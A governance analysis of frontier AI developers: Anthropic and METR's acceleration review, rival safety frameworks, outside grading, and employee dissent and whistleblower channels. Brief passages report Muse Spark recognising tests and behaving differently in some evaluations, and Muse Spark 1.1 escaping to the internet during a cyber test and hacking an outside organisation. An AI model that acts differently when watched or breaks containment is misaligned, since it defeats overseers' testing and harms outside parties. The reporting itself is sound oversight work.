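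The founders' power is likely to last for years. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do this without losing the special vote. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Giving away shares weakens their financial motive to rush a release, but it also leaves them controlling a company they own less of. The Trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended, so its value as a safeguard depends heavily on whose consent an amendment needs.

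### METR's place inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

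METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can publicly argue that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

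Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement and can only publish. METR has some financial independence because it relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models for its research.

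METR conducted its reviews that autumn under older terms. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of the August report's misalignment section. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the evidence behind it.

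### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

In August, Anthropic held that it had not reached dramatic acceleration. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October to check this. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

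Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* how METR reached that figure. METR plotted test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones that were better than any public model. Around October 2025 the line became about twice as steep. METR found that extra computing power did not explain the change. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

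Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Tests of well-specified tasks may also exaggerate progress in research, because much of research is deciding what to work on.

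McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. The safety argument is reasonable, since a faster race would increase the danger. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position, and McCandlish was the officer responsible for judging whether the company had crossed its threshold.

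METR published its review of the August report at the same time, on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, reading the evidence and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

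On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The wording also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August assessment was wrong.

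The finding does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy requires a delay only if one of its two conditions about competitors applies, although the measures on Anthropic's own list, such as the security projects and complete logs, now matter more. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the company activated part of its policy and that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

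It is unclear whether the finding makes outside review of the next Risk Report compulsory. The requirement applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its finding on future models and the general pace of progress. If the company decides that no current model has crossed the threshold, review of the next report will remain voluntary unless the Trust requests it. The policy makes McCandlish responsible for interpreting such unclear cases.

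## How do Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI compare?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish who makes the final decision on a model. Microsoft assigns the decision to a group of senior executives. Google DeepMind and xAI do not identify the decision-maker in their frameworks.

All four companies replaced their frameworks in the first half of 2026. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February. OpenAI's document for regulators has the same name. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* followed in April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. Google (2026) also describes some of its internal bodies in a separate update on responsible AI.

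| Responsibility in the Code | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: is there a board committee for AI risk? | Not stated. Google's separate update describes a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors | Not stated, beyond a mention of "board oversight" | Not stated. The whole board oversees product and regulatory compliance | Not stated |
| Ownership: who approves a release? | An unnamed "appropriate governance function". Google's separate update names a Launch Review forum | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The Chief AI Officer | Not stated |
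| Ownership: who can overrule that decision? | Not stated, beyond a mention of "escalation procedures" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Support and monitoring: who assesses the risk? | Not stated, beyond internal and external experts "as needed" | Not stated | The Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated |
| Support and monitoring: is there an independent risk executive? | Not stated | A Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework, with no stated role in releases | No. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director who assesses risk | Not stated |
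| Assurance: does internal audit cover AI risk? | Not stated | Yes, in general terms | Not stated. An "internal governance function" reviews risk management periodically | Not stated. The company carries out legal and compliance reviews |

Someone may still do a job marked "not stated". Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are all listed companies with audit committees on their boards, but their frameworks do not connect those committees with decisions about dangerous models. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the AI Office receives fuller versions of their frameworks than the public does. Meta did not sign, so its public framework is the main account of its arrangements.

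### Google DeepMind's councils

Before an external release, and before some internal deployments, "the appropriate governance function" at Google DeepMind decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It can also let a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, go ahead without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. The company's framework does not identify this body or its members.

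The April version added a one-paragraph section on governance. It describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which closely follows the Code's wording, but does not specify who is responsible for what. Frontier Risk's newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called the governance section thin.

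Google says in a separate update that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the forum is probably the unnamed body in the framework. The AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page.

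These descriptions don't make clear how the three bodies relate to each other. If the Responsibility and Safety Council thought a model was too dangerous and the Launch Review forum wanted to release it, an outsider could not predict which would prevail. The AGI Futures Council involves some Alphabet directors directly, but they sit on it with the managers they are supposed to oversee, and Google does not say that the council can halt a release.

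The framework also lets the company consider its rivals' behaviour. If another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. At OpenAI and Anthropic, using this argument can require an extra step, either a public announcement or the consent of the board and the Trust. Google DeepMind's framework requires no such step, so the same unnamed body can accept the argument and approve the release.

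### Microsoft's executives and the joint safety board

Microsoft screens its most advanced models at four points, from the first stage of training to just before deployment, using tests of general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, staff test it for specific dangers and send the results, with a recommendation for release, to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or lower and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

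The officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether the recommendation rests on a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which none of the other three frameworks requires. This duty matters because a risk assessment is only as good as the tests behind it, but an executive who reads a written summary may struggle to notice that the evaluators gave up too early. The officers may also hand the whole task to "delegates", and the framework has no rule about how senior those delegates must be or whether they can work on the product in question.

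Microsoft is the only one of the four to mention independent internal audit, stating that its framework is subject to "broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit and board oversight". This gives auditors a basis for examining how the company applies the framework, but doesn't require them to do so at set intervals. Natasha Crampton, whom Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* identifies as Chief Responsible AI Officer, comes closest to an independent risk executive. The framework gives her responsibility for reviewing changes to the company's practices, but no role in decisions about individual models.

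Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a more unusual check, a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with OpenAI, whose models Microsoft uses in its own products. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another company's product, according to a passage quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*. Reviewers would also try to discover what the model could do. In principle, the joint board let each company question a launch that the other wanted, which a purely internal committee cannot do, but Microsoft has bypassed the board at least once, in India.

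Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, which may have lapsed or may still review models that the framework doesn't cover. Microsoft applies its detailed procedure to the frontier models it builds and to outside models it has changed substantially, which it defines as training them further with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft offers unchanged seems to fall outside that definition. It would still go through the company's general pre-release checks, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes as a central process for all its AI work.

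### Meta since its reorganisation

Meta's arrangements date from a multibillion-dollar overhaul of its AI organisation, which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, began to keep up with rivals. In June 2025 Alexandr Wang became Meta's first Chief AI Officer. He also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's most advanced models, according to his Meta biography, *Alexandr Wang*. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that it was closed, a change from Meta's earlier strategy of releasing its models openly. Meta announced its new safety framework the day Muse Spark came out, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

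Under the framework, Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk first rate the danger the model would pose without safeguards as critical, high, or moderate or lower. The rating determines which protections the model needs. After staff have built and tested those protections, Wang or the director can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. Another passage requires Wang's approval for deployment, so the director probably can't release a model alone.

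This makes it easier to see who is responsible for a release at Meta than at Google DeepMind or xAI. But the head of the group that builds the model also approves it and supervises the director who assesses its risks. That structure would conflict with the Code's example arrangement, which separates risk monitoring from research and product. If the director thought a model's safeguards were inadequate and Wang disagreed, the framework describes no way for the director to take the dispute to the board.

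Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes one decision under these rules. It identifies Wang and the director, by title, as the key decision-makers on the model's risk rating. In tests before safeguards were added, Muse Spark fell in the high category for chemical and biological risks, partly because it far outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta then added filters to refuse dangerous requests and systems to detect persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower".

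The legal, policy, risk and compliance teams took part in the review, which ended in "alignment" on how widely to deploy the model. Meta doesn't record whether anyone objected. The report lists the Superintelligence Labs' preparedness team among its authors, so people in Wang's organisation wrote up the evidence for a decision that Wang had to approve.

Even so, the report contains findings that Meta might have preferred to leave out. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Meta investigated and found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which it had used to measure dangerous capabilities or decide on the launch.

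### xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI promises to designate "risk owners", who must reduce the risks assigned to them and watch for serious incidents. Its framework does not give their names or job titles, or list the risks each of them owns. It also leaves out who decides on a release. The company will go ahead only if it determines that a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but the framework does not identify who makes that judgement.

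In the previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the risk owners also periodically audited whether staff followed the framework. The same people would have reduced a risk, monitored it and audited the result, an overlap that the three lines model is meant to prevent. The June 2026 version dropped these audits and relies on legal and compliance reviews instead. Those reviews may catch a missed procedure, but a lawyer is unlikely to notice that a test of a model's biological knowledge was too easy.

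In other respects, the new version follows the Code closely. It uses the Code's term "systemic risk", covers the same four main dangers, and sets out similar steps for estimating how likely and severe each harm would be. It departs from the Code mainly on responsibility, which it covers in two sentences on governance and a short passage on risk owners. The fuller version that goes to the AI Office may identify the risk owners.

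### How outside graders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade such documents. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, along with the passage that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

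The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. The governance group covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The graders weight each criterion by how important they think it is, so a company's result depends partly on their judgement. For example, a company that scored 25% for its risk officer and 0% for internal audit would average 12.5% if the two criteria counted equally, but about 6% if audit counted three times as much.

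One criterion is whether a company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. The other eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, documented no such role and scored 0%, which was also the median.

Microsoft's current framework illustrates a score of 25%, although SaferAI graded the previous year's version. Its only sentence about the Chief Responsible AI Officer commits her to reviewing "any updates to our practices" before the company adopts them. It doesn't cover her independence, resources or power over a release, so a score of about 25% looks fair.

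Scores for internal audit were little better, with seven of the twelve companies at 0%. The median across all the governance criteria was 20%, slightly above the 18% median for the frameworks as a whole. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The ceiling for governance was 75%, further above the median than in any other group of criteria. They suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still developing. This makes weak governance harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer without solving a scientific problem.

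SaferAI's scores are already out of date because all four companies have since replaced the frameworks it graded. Meta would probably score higher on decision-making now that it names the people who approve releases. Microsoft's sentence on internal audit and board oversight would presumably earn some credit, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Google's Launch Review forum would earn nothing because it does not appear in Google's framework.

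The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, grades companies in six areas, including safety research and governance as well as their frameworks. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led five areas, including governance, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU and has signed the whole Code.

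Anthropic's first-place rankings show only that it did better than its competitors. It topped SaferAI's list with about a third of the available marks, and it led the Index a few months after giving up its central safety promise.

### Keeping promises and rewriting them

By METR's count, some of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework did not do so. The promises inside the frameworks are harder to check, because companies can change the text. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

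Meta and xAI have both made changes of this kind since then. In the earlier version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, quoted by METR, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk. The new version allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Another change makes the framework stricter, because the thresholds now also cover models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the old ones mostly covered models that would "uniquely enable" one.

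xAI removed its numerical limits. In December 2025 it promised to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Half is a very lenient limit, but an outsider could at least have checked whether a model met it. The June 2026 version mentions risk tiers and safety margins without giving any figures. It also no longer contains the promise that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

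xAI's new text does not include the justification that California's law requires for material changes, so any explanation must be in a separate document. Microsoft does publish a list of changes with its framework, which makes its revisions easier to follow, although one entry reads only "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

### What the scores miss

These graders mostly judge what companies write and disclose. The first limitation Stelling and colleagues list for their study is that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. A company can therefore score well by publishing good procedures that it ignores, or badly because its careful procedures are unpublished.

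On 5 August 2026, soon after its rise in the Index, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked an outside organisation. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg to ask about the company's containment measures and how it authorises tests with reduced safety guardrails. Meta's framework had already made the Chief AI Officer responsible for the whole evaluation process. A grader could credit Meta for assigning responsibility clearly without learning whether the test environment was secure.

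## How can an employee challenge a decision, and what protects them?

Outside graders can assess only what a company publishes, while its staff know which tests they rushed and which safeguards they doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies that let staff raise such concerns. These policies are more useful to an employee who has seen someone break a rule than to one who thinks the company followed its rules but made the wrong decision.

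Employees need a way to dispute a judgement as well as a way to report a breach. In the imaginary launch, a model scored 47% on a biological weapons test. If the company had released the model before the chief risk officer saw the score, an employee could report a breach of the safety framework, and an investigator could check the dates. If everyone had followed the procedure and the chief executive had judged that 47% was safe enough, an evaluator who disagreed would have no breach to report, even if they were right that the model was dangerous.

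### Five powers, from comment to regulator

The weakest way an employee can challenge a decision is to comment before someone else makes it. This works only if the employee sees the evidence in time and the decision-maker reads the comment. Staff comments on Anthropic's draft Risk Reports reach the two executives who decide, but the company's policy does not require either of them to reply.

Formal dissent is stronger because someone must answer it. It requires a specific decision to object to, a known decision-maker, and a rule that the decision-maker must reply in writing before acting. The published frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI do not identify who makes the decision, so they are not enough to build such a procedure.

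An appeal takes an objection past the decision-maker, if necessary to the board. The person who hears it must have taken no part in the decision and know enough to judge it, and staff must be able to reach that person without an executive's permission. TheZvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said the company's HR department gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. OpenAI later fired him.

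Raising a concern with the board may also achieve little if nobody has to respond. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays a report that staff warned managers and the board about internal security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that managers cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security. In August 2026, according to one source in that report, a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers in his division to security work.

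When employees have authority to stop work, the activity halts unless someone shows that it can safely continue. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who spots a defect pulls a cord, and the line stops if the team leader cannot fix the problem in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breakouts works in a similar way. This authority needs a clear trigger and managers who tolerate false alarms. It suits a model misbehaving during a test, but it would suit a disputed release less well because any one of thousands of employees could hold up a launch.

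Reporting to a regulator is potentially an employee's strongest option, since a regulator can compel the company to act. Its strength in practice depends on the law, and the European Commission has much broader powers than California's attorney general. Regulators also need staff who can judge technical evidence, and they seldom act quickly enough to fit a launch schedule.

### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

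Anthropic has a separate policy for staff who suspect a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its changelog, the company issued the current version internally in February 2026 and published it in March.

An employee can begin with an informal inquiry, a step Anthropic added in this version, to ask whether something might be a breach without accusing anyone. This helps because many suspected breaches will turn out to be misunderstandings, and a person who is unsure may not want to start an investigation. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy in unclear cases, so the person who explains a rule may be the one who applied it.

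The employee can then make a formal report, by name or anonymously. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, Anthropic uses a reporting tool from an outside company, NAVEX. People who work for Anthropic's research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

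Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach in proportion to its seriousness, and document its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejected. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The main weakness is that the officer who approves models also receives and handles complaints about whether the company followed the policy. Suppose the officer approved a model based on a risk assessment that an evaluator believes left out a required analysis. If the company treats the evaluator's complaint as one about the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. If it treats the complaint as one about the evaluation team's work, the officer could end up investigating the basis of their own approval.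 The policy does not specify who decides which kind of complaint it is.

Sending the report to another executive only partly solves the problem. That executive probably reports to the chief executive, who shares the final decision on Risk Reports with the officer, and the policy has no special route for complaints about the chief executive. The quarterly update is a better safeguard, because an investigator cannot keep a report from the board simply by rejecting it. But the company writes the update, which may reach directors up to three months after the report.

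The channel is also narrow in scope. AIWI stresses that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other legal violations and misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published. What the channel covers also depends on the commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, training a dangerous model without the required safeguards breached that policy, but under version 3 it might not.

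The policy offers an employee who thinks a risk assessment is simply wrong nothing beyond the chance to comment on the draft.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January 2026, explicitly distinguishes between rules and judgements, with one procedure for misconduct and another for "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
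|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, retaliation, leaks, intentional violations of AI policies | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards, gaps in launch processes |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with subject experts |
| What they ask | Did someone break a law or a company policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
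| Who else may learn of it | The audit committee, if the allegations are serious | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" |
| Timetable | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, in normal cases | None |

Staff can use an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, for either kind of report. The compliance team can write back without learning who the reporter is.

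Oddly, the policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, although it counts an intentional violation of an AI policy as misconduct. If a team forgot to run a required test, a colleague's report would therefore probably lead to a review rather than an investigation, even though the company had broken its own rule.

OpenAI's policy offers more than Anthropic's to an employee who disputes a judgement, because the employee does not have to allege a breach. However, the compliance team examines how the company made the decision, not whether it was right, and can close the matter if it finds that the appropriate people were involved. It doesn't have to send the concern to the board committee or give a reasoned answer, and the release does not wait for the review. OpenAI warns staff that some concerns will not end to their "complete satisfaction" because people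 can disagree in good faith. That is reasonable, but a written reply would at least show the employee that someone with authority had considered the argument.

The policy also allows staff to report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. It lists federal agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. These are all public bodies, so the clause does not cover talking to a nonprofit evaluator or a journalist.

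AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. AIWI and a group of experts had assessed the previous version and sent their findings to OpenAI's leaders, so AIWI has some stake in the revision.

Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that tell staff to report violations and prohibit retaliation. As listed companies, both must also let staff complain anonymously about accounting. Neither arrangement is designed for a dispute about a dangerous model. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, written before Anthropic published its own, named Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies whose whistleblowing policies outsiders could not assess. Staff may not know much more than outsiders, since AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their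 company's policy. AIWI is campaigning for companies to publish these policies, and a company could use a short survey to check its own staff's awareness.

### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Two US government agencies let technical staff formally dispute a judgement even if it broke no rule. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors and has separate procedures for disagreements before and after a decision.

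Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report or a licence approval, the responsible staff must sign off on the draft. An employee who disagrees can file a non-concurrence, a form that sets out their reasons. Their supervisor adds comments, and the official who will sign the document must respond in writing before issuing it. The official can still issue the document despite the objection. The employee can ask the agency to publish the record.

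Once the agency has settled its position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of experts who were not involved in the decision examines the opinion, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's most senior career official.

Michael Peck used both procedures. He was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. After a new earthquake fault was discovered nearby, he argued that the plant no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand the shaking. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing opinion in July 2013. The plant kept running throughout, and the agency rejected his opinion and, in September 2014, his appeal. By then he was teaching at the agency's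 training centre in Tennessee.

Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises its staff. But the answer took more than a year. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer worried about cracked steam generator tubes, waited about a decade for an expert committee to report on his concerns. Its 2001 report agreed that some of them deserved more research. At the pace of AI releases, a developer that copied the second procedure unchanged would often answer after it had replaced the model in question.

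The NRC also prohibits retaliation against people who use the procedures, with mixed results. In a 2018 internal study of reprisals and the fear of them, some staff who had formally disagreed with the agency reported that their careers had suffered, for example through lower performance ratings. These were the employees' own perceptions, and managers could have had other reasons for the low ratings. But colleagues who hear such accounts may keep quiet even if the accounts are inaccurate.

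### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA's procedure grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board blamed NASA's organisational culture as well as the foam, and recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme's budget and schedule.

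NASA now expects each person involved in a decision to choose one of three positions: agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The middle option lets an engineer record a doubt without starting a dispute.

If someone does dissent, both sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their separate positions and their recommendations, and take this account to the next level of management. If that does not settle the matter, it can go up as far as NASA's head, the Administrator. NASA aims to resolve a dissent before acting on the decision, but a manager can proceed at risk in the meantime after informing the next level up. This is a workable way to keep a single objector from freezing a project, and it also prevents a manager from going ahead without telling a superior.

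A similar disagreement reached the top of NASA before the shuttle flight of July 2006. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, recorded a "no-go" because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. O'Connor and Scolese chose not to press the matter further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, but one safe flight can't show whether the risk was acceptable.

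Neither man's career seems to have suffered for it. O'Connor remained head of safety for about five more years, and Scolese became NASA's third-ranking official and later its acting head. But both were already among the agency's most senior staff, so their experience may not reassure a junior engineer.

| Procedure | Can staff dispute a judgement? | Who responds? | Before the decision takes effect? |
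|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Yes | The official who signs the document | Yes |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Yes | A senior manager, advised by a panel | No |
| NASA formal dissent | Yes | The next level up, as far as the Administrator | Normally, unless a manager proceeds at risk |
| Anthropic noncompliance report | No, only a suspected breach | The officer or another recipient | No rule |
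| OpenAI safety concern | Yes, but the review covers only how the company decided | The compliance team | No rule |

An AI developer could adopt most of NASA's procedure quickly, since it needs little more than a form, a deadline and a named person at each level. Publishing the objections would be harder, because a dissent about biological weapons might contain dangerous details. Employees of private companies also have less protection. Federal employees have civil service rights, while most American companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless the dismissal breaks a specific law.

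### What OpenAI's staff risked in 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*, an article on that year's departures. After press reports in May, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

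That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and it began to remove them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company now promises that no such clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an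 independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The following month, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements with staff illegally discouraged them from reporting to regulators (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after this criticism.

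The request to protect staff who go public is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who is sincere but mistaken about a risk could reveal a trade secret or a dangerous method, and the company couldn't undo the damage. The signatories tried to limit this by making public disclosure a last resort, but this only helps if employees have other channels that work.

### Whistleblower protection in California

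SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made part of the letter law. It protects "covered employees", who are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would normally include an evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but might not include a product engineer who found a dangerous capability by chance. California's general labour law also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

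A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require the employee to identify a broken rule, so it is the closest American law comes to protecting someone who disputes a developer's judgement. But a researcher who thinks a release adds a modest and uncertain amount of risk would probably not meet that standard.

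Once an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because an employer can nearly always give another reason. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors receive quarterly reports, unless the employee has accused them. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state, which should give the first public indication of how often they do so.

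SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, campaign groups or outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic now rely heavily on outside evaluators to try to show that their models are safe, so the outsiders an employee would most naturally turn to may be people the law doesn't protect them for telling.

### Europe's directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects more people than SB 53, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers can also go straight to the authorities. If an employer penalises them after a report, it must prove that the report was not the reason.

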